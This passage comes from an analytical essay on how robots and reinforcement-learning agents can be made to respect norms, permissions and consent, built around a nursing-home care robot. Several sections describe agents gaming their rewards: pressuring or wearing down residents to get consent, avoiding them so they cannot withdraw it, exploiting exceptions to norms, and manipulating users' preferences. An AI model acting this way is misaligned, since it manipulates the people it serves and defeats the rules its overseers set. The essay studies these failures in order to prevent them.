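The first term is the task reward as a share of its maximum. Each $f_i$ measures compliance with norm *i*, from 0 for the most violations possible to 1 for none. The rank $w(i)$ is higher for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. The base *b* sets how much more each rank counts than the one below it. A large enough *b* reproduces a strict order, while the norms and the task count almost equally when *b* is near 1.

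Suppose the bedroom rule has rank 2 and prompt delivery of medicine has rank 1. A robot that stays in its dock scores 1 on the first norm and 0 on the second. A robot that works scores 0.99 and 0.9. Before the task reward, which adds at most 1, a base of 10 gives the idle robot 100 points and the working robot 99 + 9 = 108. A base of 100 gives the idle robot 10,000 points and the working robot 9,990, so the idle robot scores higher.

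Neufeld and colleagues chose penalties using a base *b* of 10, then calculated the penalties that other bases would give. Their agents had to eat a ghost early in the game and, as a lower priority, eat only blue ghosts. Raising *b* brought mostly marginal improvements in compliance with the first norm and many more violations of the second. That is good evidence against strict priority in games with unavoidable risk. But *b* sets another trade-off between norms, so the designer still has to decide how much extra risk of an intrusion to accept for a punctual delivery.

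### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about people. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that theories with absolute prohibitions cannot handle risk properly. Huemer sets out three ways such a theory might treat an act that has some probability of being the forbidden kind.

One approach is to forbid an act if there is any risk that it is impermissible. This rules out almost everything, since nearly any act might break some forgotten promise. The normative supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues tested on Pac-Man did roughly this, treating any move that could lead to eating a ghost as if it would. That is workable in Pac-Man, where a ghost can only be eaten from the next cell, but in a nursing home it would keep the robot out of the rooms of residents who had plainly invited it in.

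Another answer is to forbid the act only when the breach is certain, but the prohibition would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

The remaining answer is a threshold, which forbids the act if the risk is above, say, 1%. Jackson and Smith object with a case about two skiers, which Tarsney retells. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each one only by shooting him. You believe that you should kill deliberate attackers to save their victims, but must never kill an innocent person who is a danger by accident. For each skier, the probability of innocence is just below your threshold, so you ought to shoot the first and you ought to shoot the second. But the probability that at least one is innocent is above the threshold, so you ought not to shoot both.

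The care robot can reach the same contradiction with two entries. If each carries a 0.8% risk of intrusion, each passes a 1% threshold, but their combined risk is 1 − 0.992² ≈ 1.6%, which exceeds it. At ten such entries a day, the robot would intrude about 29 times a year even though each entry passed the threshold.

### Can a threshold be defended?

A defender could apply the threshold to a whole series of acts, for example by limiting the probability of any violation during a shift. Huemer objects that this makes the standard for one case depend on unrelated cases. Suppose courts may run at most a 1% risk of ever punishing an innocent person. Even if they convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.001%, they should expect to punish about ten innocent people in a million convictions. They would have to keep raising the standard of proof, or a defendant's fate would depend on how many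 trials the jurors had already sat through. In the nursing home, a resident who had clearly invited the robot in might wait longer for her medicine because the robot had already taken a risk with her neighbour. The manager could avoid the delay by buying a second robot, which would have its own risk allowance.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that constraints protect individual people, so risks to different people should not be added together. Each skier has a claim against being shot if he is innocent, but the pair has no further claim. This fits the bedroom rule well, because the robot needs each resident's permission for her own room. It also suggests adding up the risk to each resident separately. Ten entries into ten different residents' rooms at a 0.8% risk each are acceptable, while ten into the same room expose one resident to a risk of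 nearly 8%.

Huemer gives a counterexample to the threshold rule. A soldier can end a war, saving many more lives than he takes, in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or have a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people. A threshold of 10% per person forbids the shooting but allows the bombing, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%. This seems to show that the threshold can't be a complete account of what we may do to people. It is a weaker objection to using the threshold for a check at the bedroom door, because by then the robot knows whose room it is about to enter. It matters more for the designer, who could keep every resident's risk low by spreading intrusions at random over a large building, even though some intrusions would be certain to happen.

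Tarsney tries to answer the complaint that any particular threshold is arbitrary. One option "stochastically dominates" another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. If obeying an absolute rule when it applies has infinite value and breaking it has infinitely negative value, then the corridor is infinitely good when consent is missing and worth 8 otherwise. The short cut is infinitely bad when consent is missing and worth 10 otherwise. The chance of getting at least 10 is *q* for the corridor and 1 − *q* for the short cut, so the corridor dominates exactly when *q* is 0.5 or more.

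The argument gives a reason for a specific threshold, but that threshold is far too lax for a bedroom. Tarsney concedes that it looks implausible for serious wrongs, such as when a judge punishes someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He presents it as a minimum that stricter principles could add to.

To deal with the skiers, Tarsney proposes to judge only single choices, so a series of choices is acceptable if each choice in it is. The drawback is that you may shoot both skiers with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately. He tests this proposal with a chain of cases. In the first, a person runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If that is permissible, it seems permissible to do it a thousand times, then to do it a thousand times at once by pressing a thousand buttons, then to press one master button that does the same. In the last case,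 someone kills ten people whose names she knows to save ten thousand. Tarsney thinks the least bad place for an absolutist to stop is where a thousand separate choices become a single choice.

A nurse decides about one door at a time, but a designer who sets the threshold at 1% makes one choice that covers thousands of entries, and can predict that some will be intrusions. This does not necessarily make it wrong to use the robot, since courts also convict people knowing that they will make some mistakes. But an absolute ban on intrusion cannot by itself explain why the designer chose 1% rather than 2%.

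Other philosophers have changed the theory of value instead. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that no fixed threshold for the probability of wrongdoing can meet a set of plausible conditions. One condition is that if an agent must choose between two equally good acts, only the less wrongful one is permissible. Suppose the robot must pass through one of two bedrooms, and the chance that it lacks consent is 3% for the first and 30% for the second. A 1% threshold forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the first.

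Lee-Stronach shows that two other rules meet the conditions. One is a lexicographic order, though under it any chance of doing right, however slight, outweighs any amount of good. The other puts an upper bound on the total value of lesser goods. In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn also find this approach promising for weighing lives against minor ailments. Suppose that saved time can never be worth more than 50 points in total, and an intrusion subtracts 100. No amount of saved time can justify an action that is sure to intrude, but a 1% risk of intrusion subtracts only 1 point, so small risks don't paralyse the robot. However, a 40% risk subtracts only 40 points, so enough saved time could still justify it. Like the penalty of 10, the bound protects residents best when the robot is sure that they have refused.

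In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) rejects the multiplication altogether. On this view, moral rules apply to kinds of act, and risk changes which kind an act is. Seriously endangering a bystander is a different kind of act from exposing her to a trivial risk. The boundary between them is vague, so a tiny change in risk can't turn a forbidden act into a permitted one. This describes how people think about risk better than a formula does. A nurse would distinguish entering a room with real doubts from entering with none, without quoting a percentage. But a program needs a definite answer at every door, so somebody has to replace the vague boundary with a numerical threshold. Tenenbaum's account can still help that person understand that the threshold is meant to separate different kinds of act.

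None of these replies shows that a robot can do without a threshold or an exchange rate. Counting risks separately for each resident seems the most useful reply, because the bedroom rule protects each resident individually.

### What to do after a breach

A robot that accepts even a small risk of entering a forbidden room will sometimes enter one. It then needs a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once an agent has broken another norm and specifies what it must do next. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a well-known example with three norms about a cottage: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

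The rule about the sea is an exception, so a seaside fence breaks no rule and may be any colour. The rule about white paint is a contrary-to-duty obligation. A white inland fence is better than one of another colour, but it still breaches the ban on fences. Standard deontic logic cannot express this kind of obligation. Having a white fence implies having a fence, so in that logic a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban.

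For the care robot, the equivalent rule is that if it is in a bedroom without permission, it must leave at once. If a designer wrote this as an exception, the robot could enter a bedroom without permission as long as it left at once. It could then take the short cut, going in by one door and promptly leaving by the other, which is what the rule was meant to prevent.

A shield that only removes forbidden actions cannot guide a robot that is already in a room without permission. Suppose one door is two steps behind the robot and the other is four steps ahead. If the rule forbids *being* in the room without permission, then going back, going on and standing still all breach it for at least one more step, so the shield removes every action. If the rule forbids only *entering*, the robot has already entered, so the shield removes nothing and the robot may stay indefinitely. According to Neufeld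 and colleagues' 2022 paper, linear temporal logic, which designers usually use to specify shields, cannot handle an obligation that applies only when another is violated.

A penalty of *c* for each step spent inside does guide the robot. Going back incurs a total penalty of 2*c* and leaves the robot with a delivery worth 8 by the corridor, while going on incurs 4*c* and leaves it with one worth 10, so it goes back if *c* is more than 1. The approach also worked when Neufeld and colleagues gave Pac-Man agents a duty to stop for one turn after eating a forbidden ghost. Another norm required the agents to eat a ghost, so they broke the ban about once a game. Those trained with DQN always stopped afterwards, and those trained with PPO failed to stop about three times in a thousand games.

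A robot's duty to make amends should not depend on whether it was at fault. *Duty and Doubt* aims to develop a decision theory for a kind of ethics in which a permissible act can still wrong someone, and so call for an apology or reparation. If the robot entered at a risk of 0.5% and the resident objects, it should leave and report the intrusion, even though its threshold allowed the entry.

### When every action is forbidden

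Norms can also conflict before anyone has broken one. Suppose a robot must either block a fire exit or enter a bedroom uninvited. A shield that removes both options leaves the permitted set empty, so the robot does whatever its programmer chose as a default. If the default is to stop, the robot stays in front of the exit, although nobody judged that to be the better choice.

Hatschka and colleagues give each norm a level and a weight. The levels form a lexicographic order, and at each level their program minimises the total weight of violations. If keeping exits clear is at a higher level than staying out of bedrooms, the robot enters a bedroom when it would otherwise have to block an exit. Within a level, the weights of violations add up. If blocking the exit has a weight of 3 and waking a resident has a weight of 1, the robot would wake two residents to keep the exit clear, but not four.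 The designer can therefore allow trade-offs between some norms and rule them out between others.

The same method handles contrary-to-duty obligations, because the other norms still apply when one is broken. Hatschka and colleagues used it to filter Pac-Man's moves, so ranked norms need not be part of the reward. Someone who wants to settle permission before optimisation can use the filter to identify the permitted actions or, if there are none, the least bad one.

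When no action complies, the normative supervisor scores actions by a rule that draws on an idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed apparent conflicts between commands in the Vedas. He favoured the command that conflicts with the fewest others. The supervisor therefore counts norms but does not weigh them, so blocking a fire exit would count the same as crossing a bedroom. Ranking the norms avoids that problem, but someone has to decide the ranks first.

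### Who draws the boundary

Uncertainty changes what it means to settle permission first. The filter can't remove exactly the forbidden actions, because it doesn't know exactly which they are. It can only keep those that are unlikely enough to breach a norm:

$$P(s) = \{a : \Pr(a \text{ breaches a norm} \mid \text{evidence}) \le \tau\}$$

Lowering the threshold τ reduces intrusions on residents who would not welcome the robot, but adds needless detours around residents who would. If one intrusion is as bad as *k* needless detours, the threshold that does least harm is 1/(1 + *k*), so a threshold of 1% treats an intrusion as 99 times as bad as a needless detour. Whoever chooses τ to define the permitted set is therefore setting the exchange rate that this approach was meant to avoid.

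The choice of how much risk to accept still belongs in the threshold τ more than in the reward. With a penalty of 100, the acceptable risk rises from 2% to 9% when a trolley blocks the corridor, but τ stays at 1% until someone changes it. The nursing home can publish τ, and residents can dispute it. They should also be able to dispute what the limit covers, since 1% per entry allows far more intrusions than 1% per resident per year.

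A designer can also make the choice without noticing. Many programs that classify images or sounds return whichever label is more probable, so a robot that relies on such a program to recognise consent has a threshold of 50%.

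## Permissions that people grant, refuse and withdraw

Even a care robot that never misread a resident's answer would need her permission to enter her bedroom. Her agreement makes entering permissible, although nothing about the robot, the room or the delivery has changed. A reward function can make the robot respond to her permission, but it is less clear that it could ever create that permission.

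### Liberties and powers

The American legal scholar Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld distinguished liberties from powers in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). You have a liberty (Hohfeld called it a "privilege") to do something if you have no duty to refrain from it. You have a power if you can choose to change someone's rights or duties, as when you sell a car or appoint an agent. A liberty is a permission, and someone with the relevant power can create or remove it.

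In the nursing home, the resident has a right that the robot stay out of her room, and its operator has a matching duty to keep it out. When she consents, she uses a power to cancel that duty, which leaves the operator at liberty to send the robot in. The duty stays in place if she refuses, and it returns if she consents and later withdraws her consent. Neither the operator nor the designer has the power to cancel it. Under the emergency exception, a fire lifts the ban without anyone choosing to lift it.

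Hohfeld thought that lawyers used "licence" loosely, and that strictly it refers to the facts that create a privilege, not to the privilege itself. It helps to distinguish a robot's permission from its records just as carefully. A robot's state can record that a resident agreed to let it in, and its reward can depend on that record. If a programmer changes the record from "no" to "yes", the penalty for entering disappears and the robot goes in, but the resident has not agreed. Setting the penalty to zero would also make the robot go in without giving it permission.

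Changing a reward could grant a permission in one kind of case. Suppose the home's manager has authority over the kitchen, and everyone treats the robot's settings as the place where she announces her decisions. She would then permit the robot to enter by setting the kitchen penalty to zero, much as she might by signing a form. But the permission would come from her authority and the shared convention, so a technician who made the same change without her approval would not grant it.

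### Consent that changes after training

Residents move in, change their minds and make exceptions long after the robot's training has ended. The home could retrain the robot whenever permissions change. If it retrains the robot overnight, a resident who withdraws consent at nine in the morning will have to put up with the robot crossing her room until the next day. Retraining might be acceptable for a permission that seldom changes, such as access to a storeroom, but it is too slow for access to a bedroom.

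The designer can avoid this delay by training the robot once with a consent variable *c* in its state, which is 1 when the resident's consent is on record and 0 when it is not. Leaving emergencies aside, the reward for a trip through the bedroom is then

$$R = 10 - 3(1 - c)$$

If the robot has been trained with both values of *c*, a resident's change of mind affects its next decision. But the designer has to foresee what residents will say. One may agree to the short cut only while her daughter is visiting, and another may want no interruptions during prayers. A policy that receives only *c* cannot apply these conditions, so another program must work out whether they hold and set *c* accordingly.

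That program is already close to a lookup, in which the robot checks a register of permissions immediately before it acts and rules out any action the register does not allow. Staff can add a new condition to the register without changing the policy. The designer still has to train the robot with the lookup in place, as with the normative supervisor.

The robot also has to keep checking that it has permission while it acts. Crossing a bedroom might take half a minute, and the resident can change her mind when the robot is halfway across. Under common law, a visitor whose permission to be on someone's land has ended has a reasonable time to leave. By that standard, the robot does nothing wrong by being in the room when she withdraws permission, unlike a robot that came in uninvited, but it should leave by the nearer door even if the other one is on its route.

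### Robots that keep a register

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes an early register of this kind, built for Baxter, a two-armed research robot. Baxter stored permissions for particular objects, such as whether it could throw away a certain wallet, and checked them before acting. It also stored the probability that each person owned each object, and general norms, such as a ban on throwing away anything that someone owned. It treated any action that wasn't forbidden as allowed.

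People could update all of this by talking to the robot. In one demonstration, Baxter was clearing a table when a user stopped it with "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter interpreted the reprimand as a claim of ownership, a ban on discarding that object and a more general norm. It then correctly predicted that the other red objects belonged to the same user, so it left them alone.

Tan and colleagues also tested the system in a simulation with 20 blocks and three people. When the robot knew who owned what and had been told the permissions for every block, the rules it inferred were 99.5% accurate. With permissions for only a quarter of the blocks, accuracy fell to 78.7%, compared with 58.3% for assuming everything was allowed. In another test, the robot had to collect all the blocks or throw them all away, and received a correction after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes per task, while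 a robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away. The robot learned quickly, but some of its mistakes were attempts to do something forbidden. A care robot that learned this way would sometimes act against residents' wishes before it knew what they were.

In another demonstration, a second user asked Baxter to throw away an object that it had classed as the first user's, and Baxter refused and apologised. When the second user claimed that the object was his alone and asked again, Baxter threw it away. The robot recorded permissions but did not check who had the power to change them, so a visitor could get such a robot to enter a resident's bedroom by telling it that the room was his.

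Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, drove a humanoid robot called Pepper to ten places on a university campus, including bathrooms, offices and kitchens. In each place, Pepper guessed what kind of room it was in, then asked a person up to three yes-or-no questions about which of six actions were permitted there. It stored a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and could widen that number to a range when it received further answers about the same kind of room. It learned, for instance, that it was allowed to capture images in a kitchen but not in a bathroom. Ayub and Wagner left using these answers to choose actions for future work.

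Pepper's permissions were attached to kinds of room, which suits a rule about noise in libraries but not consent. If one resident lets the robot into her bedroom, her permission doesn't cover the bedroom next door. A register of consent therefore has to record who gave each permission, what it covers, when it ends and who may cancel it. The permission base that Ciabattoni and colleagues proposed would let a robot derive further permissions from such a register, but it relies on the original permissions having come from someone entitled to grant them.

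### What a yes is worth

A robot can also affect the answers it gets. Suppose nobody has asked the resident yet, asking costs the robot 0.5 in time, and she will agree with probability *p*. Consent raises the value of the delivery from 8 to 10, so asking is worth

$$10p + 8(1 - p) - 0.5 = 7.5 + 2p$$

This exceeds 8 when *p* is above 0.25. So far the incentive is sensible, because the robot asks people who are fairly likely to agree and doesn't disturb the others.

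But the robot gains from anything that raises *p*, the chance that she agrees. If she would agree half the time, asking is worth 8.5. If she would agree nine times in ten when the robot blocks her view of the television or catches her half asleep, asking then is worth 9.3. The pressure adds 0.8, so the robot will use any form of pressure that has this effect and lowers its reward by less than that. On a day when a linen trolley blocks the corridor and the alternative is worth only 1, the same 0.4 rise in *p* is worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6.

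A refusal also gives the robot no reason to stop asking. If each request has a 50% chance of success regardless of earlier refusals, the robot needs two requests on average. Asking until she gives in is then worth 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than asking once is worth. The robot can also gain by avoiding her so that she can't withdraw her consent. Suppose she agreed this morning, and there is a 30% chance that she will change her mind and tell the robot if they meet in the hall. Avoiding her is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

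The robot doesn't need to understand persuasion to learn these tactics. Trial-and-error learning will find them if they work on the people or simulated people it trains with. Settling permission before optimisation doesn't prevent this, because the robot checks a register of permissions that its own conduct has helped to fill. Consent obtained by threats or deception is often invalid in law and morality, so the register could contain a yes when the robot lacks permission.

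The designer can ban some tactics directly, for example by allowing only one request per delivery. It is harder to list every tone of voice, position and moment that might wear a resident down.

### Bringing about an exception

This problem is a form of norm avoidance, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* tries to define and prevent. One example is the simulated taxi that waited until evening so that it could speed. The thesis also mentions people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks. They broke no rule, but the exception was meant for people who had dogs anyway.

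In the thesis's terms, a norm is "defeated" when an exception to it applies. An agent that then does what the norm would otherwise forbid needs one of two excuses. One is that something outside its control defeated the norm and it had no compliant way to reach its goal. The other is that it defeated the norm while pursuing some goal by compliant means, and could not have reached that goal without defeating it. An agent with neither excuse is avoiding the norm. (The formal definition is worded as if the agent needed both excuses, but the thesis's explanation and test cases treat either as enough.)

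The tests are six small decision problems that cover the possible combinations of three conditions: whether the agent itself defeated the norm, whether a compliant route to the goal existed, and whether a second goal gave the agent a reason to defeat the norm.

| Case | Exception | Behaviour the thesis counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Car at a blocked road, no detour | It may use the pavement if the road is blocked | Use the pavement |
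| Car at a blocked road, with a detour | The same | Take the detour |
| Household energy agent | It may buy from the national grid if it has used less than its best amount of shared energy | Use the best amount and buy nothing |
| Energy agent that can share with neighbours | The same | Share energy, then buy |
| Tram at an ordinary stop | It may speed if it is late | Leave on time |
| Tram at a crowded stop | The same | Wait for the extra passengers, then keep to the limit and shorten the next stop |

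An agent that simply maximised its reward behaved correctly only in the first case. At the ordinary stop, for example, the tram waited to pick up more passengers and then sped to make up the time.

The thesis proposes three lexicographic orders as remedies. The simplest, Lex, ranks options first by fewest outright violations, then by least use of exceptions that the agent is responsible for, and last by reward. An agent is responsible for an exception if it took an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. Lex gave the right result in four cases. In the detour case, the agent wrongly took the pavement, because it had not caused the blockage and the pavement was quicker.

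A second version, Lex-C, also tries to reach as many goals as possible and then to rely on as few exceptions as possible, whoever caused them, before it considers reward. It got five cases right. The last version, Lex-O, adds the excuse about pursuing another goal by compliant means, so it also lets the energy agent share with its neighbours and then buy, and it got all six right. The cases are tiny, involve no chance and follow the definition closely, so these scores show that the remedies implement the definition, but not whether it captures what people object to. The thesis notes that the definition misses agents that defeat norms for one another.

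Consent is a hard case for these remedies. A robot that asks a resident for permission makes the exception more likely, so it is responsible for defeating the ban. Because the corridor was also available all along, Lex would keep the robot there even after she said yes. Lex-C and Lex-O would do so even if she had offered her consent unprompted, because they rank a route that needs no exception above a faster one that does. That ranking seems right for a car on the pavement, where the exception is a last resort, but wrong when a resident has told the robot to come through, since she has removed any reason to stay out. How the robot obtained consent makes the difference, and the remedies do not account for it.

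### Taking away the motive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes an objective that removes an agent's incentive to control "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. A person's political beliefs are one example. An agent has this incentive when its actions can influence a delicate variable and that variable influences its reward. The proposed objective instead values each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate variable developed as it would have under some default behaviour.

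They illustrate it with a robot that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. If the person's position is a delicate variable, the objective values the short way as though the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short way. The robot can therefore respond to the delicate variable without trying to control it.

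A resident's consent could be delicate in the same sense. Suppose the default is that the robot doesn't ask, so her answer stays at no. Asking is then worth 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, and pressuring her is worth no more than that, so the robot takes the corridor, which is worth 8. If she invites it in without being asked, it takes the short cut. Treating consent this way removes the robot's motive to pressure her, but also its motive to ask politely.

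Changing the default doesn't restore the robot's incentive to ask politely. If the default is to ask once, with a 50% chance of a yes, the objective uses that 50% chance whatever the robot actually does. Staying silent is then worth 9 and asking is worth 8.5. The designer therefore has to set rules for when the robot asks and what words it uses, or have a nurse ask. In either case, the designer has to use the path-specific objective to keep the robot from choosing its other actions to get a yes.

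*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later supported the link between incentives and aims. It proves, for a formal definition of intention, that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision influences the outcome and the outcome influences its utility. Under that definition, a robot whose objective ignores the effect of consent cannot pressure a resident with the intention of getting her consent.

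The robot might still influence her without intending to. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on a simulated system that recommends articles, treating users' tastes as delicate. The objective slowed the drift in those tastes with no real loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But tastes still drifted, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. A frail resident may likewise say yes because a large machine is waiting at her door, although nobody designed it to have that effect.

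Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, are more pessimistic about finding a general solution. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it changes him, and he then rates each further one at 100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it has more than two steps. Judging everything by his initial views avoids this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose preferences can change, and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing. Recording the person's preferences in the state does not help, because somebody must still decide which preferences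 should count.

Changes of mind may be easier to handle for consent than for preferences. If a resident agreed yesterday and refuses today, her latest valid decision stands, because the power to consent normally includes the power to withdraw consent. This is harder to apply if she has dementia, or if she said last week that the robot should ignore her when she is confused. Someone then has to decide which of her statements was valid, because this can't be determined from the robot's objective.

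### Confirmation rules and licences

On 2 December 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethics. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to begin work on the standards, so the ethics standard is not yet in force.

China plans to set a standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots, which 周 and 张 (2026) described for the state news agency Xinhua in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. A user would have to actively confirm intimate physical contact. The robot would also have to remind people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on, and have a single control that turns off its emotional mode. Manufacturers such as UBTech and Unitree are helping to draft the standard, according to Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid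 robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*.

Requiring active confirmation makes prohibition the default, so a robot could not treat silence, or a general agreement signed on moving in, as permission. It would have to look up whether the person has confirmed at the moment it acts. The standard will need to define intimate contact carefully, because a care robot that helps people wash touches them all day, and a resident who has to confirm every touch may start agreeing without thinking.

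A confirmation rule doesn't by itself limit how a robot gets a person to agree, but another planned rule would forbid robots to induce emotional dependence. Guidelines on robot research that China's science ministry issued two days earlier go further for children, old people and people with disabilities. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that developers of robots for these groups should prevent over-reliance, emotional manipulation and "improper inducement". These rules target the same behaviour as a path-specific objective, though an inspector could check for a confirmation button much more easily than whether a robot lacks a motive for such behaviour.

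A public authority exercises its power to permit by issuing a licence, as a resident does by consenting. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test driverless cars on public roads and another to offer them to the public. In October 2023 the department suspended both of these permits for the company Cruise, with immediate effect. One of Cruise's cars had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the department found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver on board.

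The suspension made driverless trips unlawful within a day, although the cars' software hadn't changed. No reward function inside the cars could have kept the trips lawful. The finding about safety information also suggests that robots aren't alone in having an incentive to influence whoever grants a permission.

A state licence does not replace the consent of the people a robot works among. If a regulator licensed the care robot for use in nursing homes, each resident could still keep it out of her room. If the regulator later suspended the licence, a resident's invitation would not let the robot operate. A register can handle this by requiring entries for both the licence and the resident's consent before it allows the short cut, and by letting the regulator and the resident each cancel only their own entry.

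## How robots are trained to respect limits

So far, the care robot has chosen between whole routes. A real robot sends new targets to its motors many times a second, and engineers have to train it not to fall, hit people or damage itself before it can deliver anything. They use penalties, constraints and filters, often together on the same robot. Their results are a useful test of the three views because collisions are easy to count.

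### The reward for a walking robot

The reward for a legged robot is usually a weighted sum of many terms:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

One term in the reward function gives the robot points for moving as commanded, for example at a requested speed. Others subtract points for high motor torques, jerky movements or heavy footfalls. *SoloParkour* (2024), a method for training agile legged robots, rewards progress in a given direction, adds 0.5 for every step the robot survives, and raises any negative total to 0.

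Because all the terms go into one sum, the reward doesn't distinguish a movement that must never happen from one that merely wastes electricity. The sizes of the penalties don't reveal the difference either. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the full reward for a simple task in which a simulated agent crosses a flat area with obstacles. Apart from a safety term, it consists of the following:

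| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving straight towards the goal at full speed, per step | 20 |
| Staying active, per step | 0.01 |
| Reaching the goal | 1 |
| Hitting an obstacle or a wall | −1 |
| Running out of time | −10 |

The table penalizes lateness ten times as heavily as a crash, so if a crash ends the run, an agent that is about to run out of time would do better to hit a wall first. The main deterrent to crashing early is that the agent stops earning progress points once it is no longer active, so it loses far more than 1 point. Even with this deterrent, an agent trained on these terms alone reached the goal in only 51.4% of 1,000 random test environments.

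*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) calls it "highly laborious and time-consuming" to design a reward function's many terms and find suitable weights for them. *FastStair*, which presents a method for teaching humanoid robots to run up stairs, reports that relying heavily on task-specific rewards tends to produce unsafe behaviour, especially on stairs. It also reports that planners with hard constraints on where the robot may put its feet often make it slow. Its method uses such a planner to guide the robot's early training, then tries to undo the excess caution.

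### Constraints in place of penalties

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* moves many requirements from the reward into constraints. The researchers trained several legged robots with different bodies to cross difficult ground, in simulation and in the real world, and had to tune only one reward weight. A torque limit has a physical unit, and an engineer can often take it from the motor's data sheet, which doesn't list a weight for a torque penalty.

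This saves labour, but it doesn't show that constraints can produce walking that penalties cannot. Similarly, a well-chosen penalty did about as well as a constraint for Mestres and colleagues' squatting humanoid.

*CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", takes a simpler route. Whenever the robot violates a constraint, there is some probability δ that the run ends, and with it all further reward. *SoloParkour* uses the same method, so its robot learns to maximise the expected value of

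$$k_0 r_0 + k_0 k_1 r_1 + k_0 k_1 k_2 r_2 + \dots \qquad \text{where } k_t = \gamma(1-\delta_t)$$

Each violation multiplies the robot's rewards from that step onward by 1 − δ. If δ is 0.25, a robot that expects another 40 points loses 10. The deterrent therefore grows with the value of the task, and engineers don't have to raise it by hand when the robot gets a faster motor. Rewards must never be negative, though, because a robot in difficulty could then gain by breaking a rule to end the run. The survival bonus in *SoloParkour* helps prevent that.

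Ending the run whenever the care robot entered without permission would strengthen the earlier remedy, which was to cancel the reward for any delivery made by intruding. The robot would lose its later rewards too, so the designer wouldn't have to find every later benefit of an intrusion.

Doubt about consent brings the exchange rate back. Suppose there are ten deliveries in a shift, the corridor is always open, and each later delivery is worth 8. On the first delivery, the robot risks losing the other nine as well, so it enters when the probability *q* that consent is missing satisfies

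$$(1-q)(10+72) > 8+72$$

which means a *q* below about 2.4%. On the last delivery it has nothing more to lose, and it enters when *q* is below 20%. The resident at the end of the round would have the least protection, for no reason that she could be expected to accept.

*SoloParkour* also divides its constraints into hard and soft ones. The maximum probability that a violation ends the run is 100% from the start of training for hard constraints, but rises during training for soft ones, so that the robot can discover agile movements before the limits tighten. Some constraints are conditional norms, like the bedroom rule. The robot must stand still only when nobody has commanded it to move, and must keep its body level only on flat ground and early terrain levels.

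### A filter during training

Yang and colleagues combine a filter with a penalty. They call their method CBF-RL, after the control barrier function, a formula that engineers use to keep a machine within a safe region. It works as follows:

1. The designer writes a function $h(q)$ of the robot's position *q* that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For an obstacle, *h* is the gap between the robot and the obstacle.
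2. At each step of simulated training, the policy proposes a velocity *v*.
3. A filter checks whether $\nabla h \cdot v \ge -\alpha h$. In words, the robot may approach the obstacle no faster than α times the remaining gap, so it has to slow down as it gets closer.
4. If the velocity fails the check, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that passes, and the simulated robot moves at that velocity instead.
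5. The reward includes a safety term based on the velocity that the policy *proposed*:

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min(\nabla h \cdot v + \alpha h,\ 0) + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

6. The learning algorithm updates the policy using the task reward and the safety term together.

Suppose the gap to the obstacle is half a metre and α is 2, so the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second. If the policy proposes 1.5, the filter cuts this to 1. The first part of the safety term is −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. With σ = 0.5, the rest is about −0.63, so the whole term is about −1.13 before weighting. The robot doesn't hit the obstacle, but it still loses reward for proposing the higher speed. The Pac-Man policy that kept recommending a forbidden move was never trained with a penalty like this.

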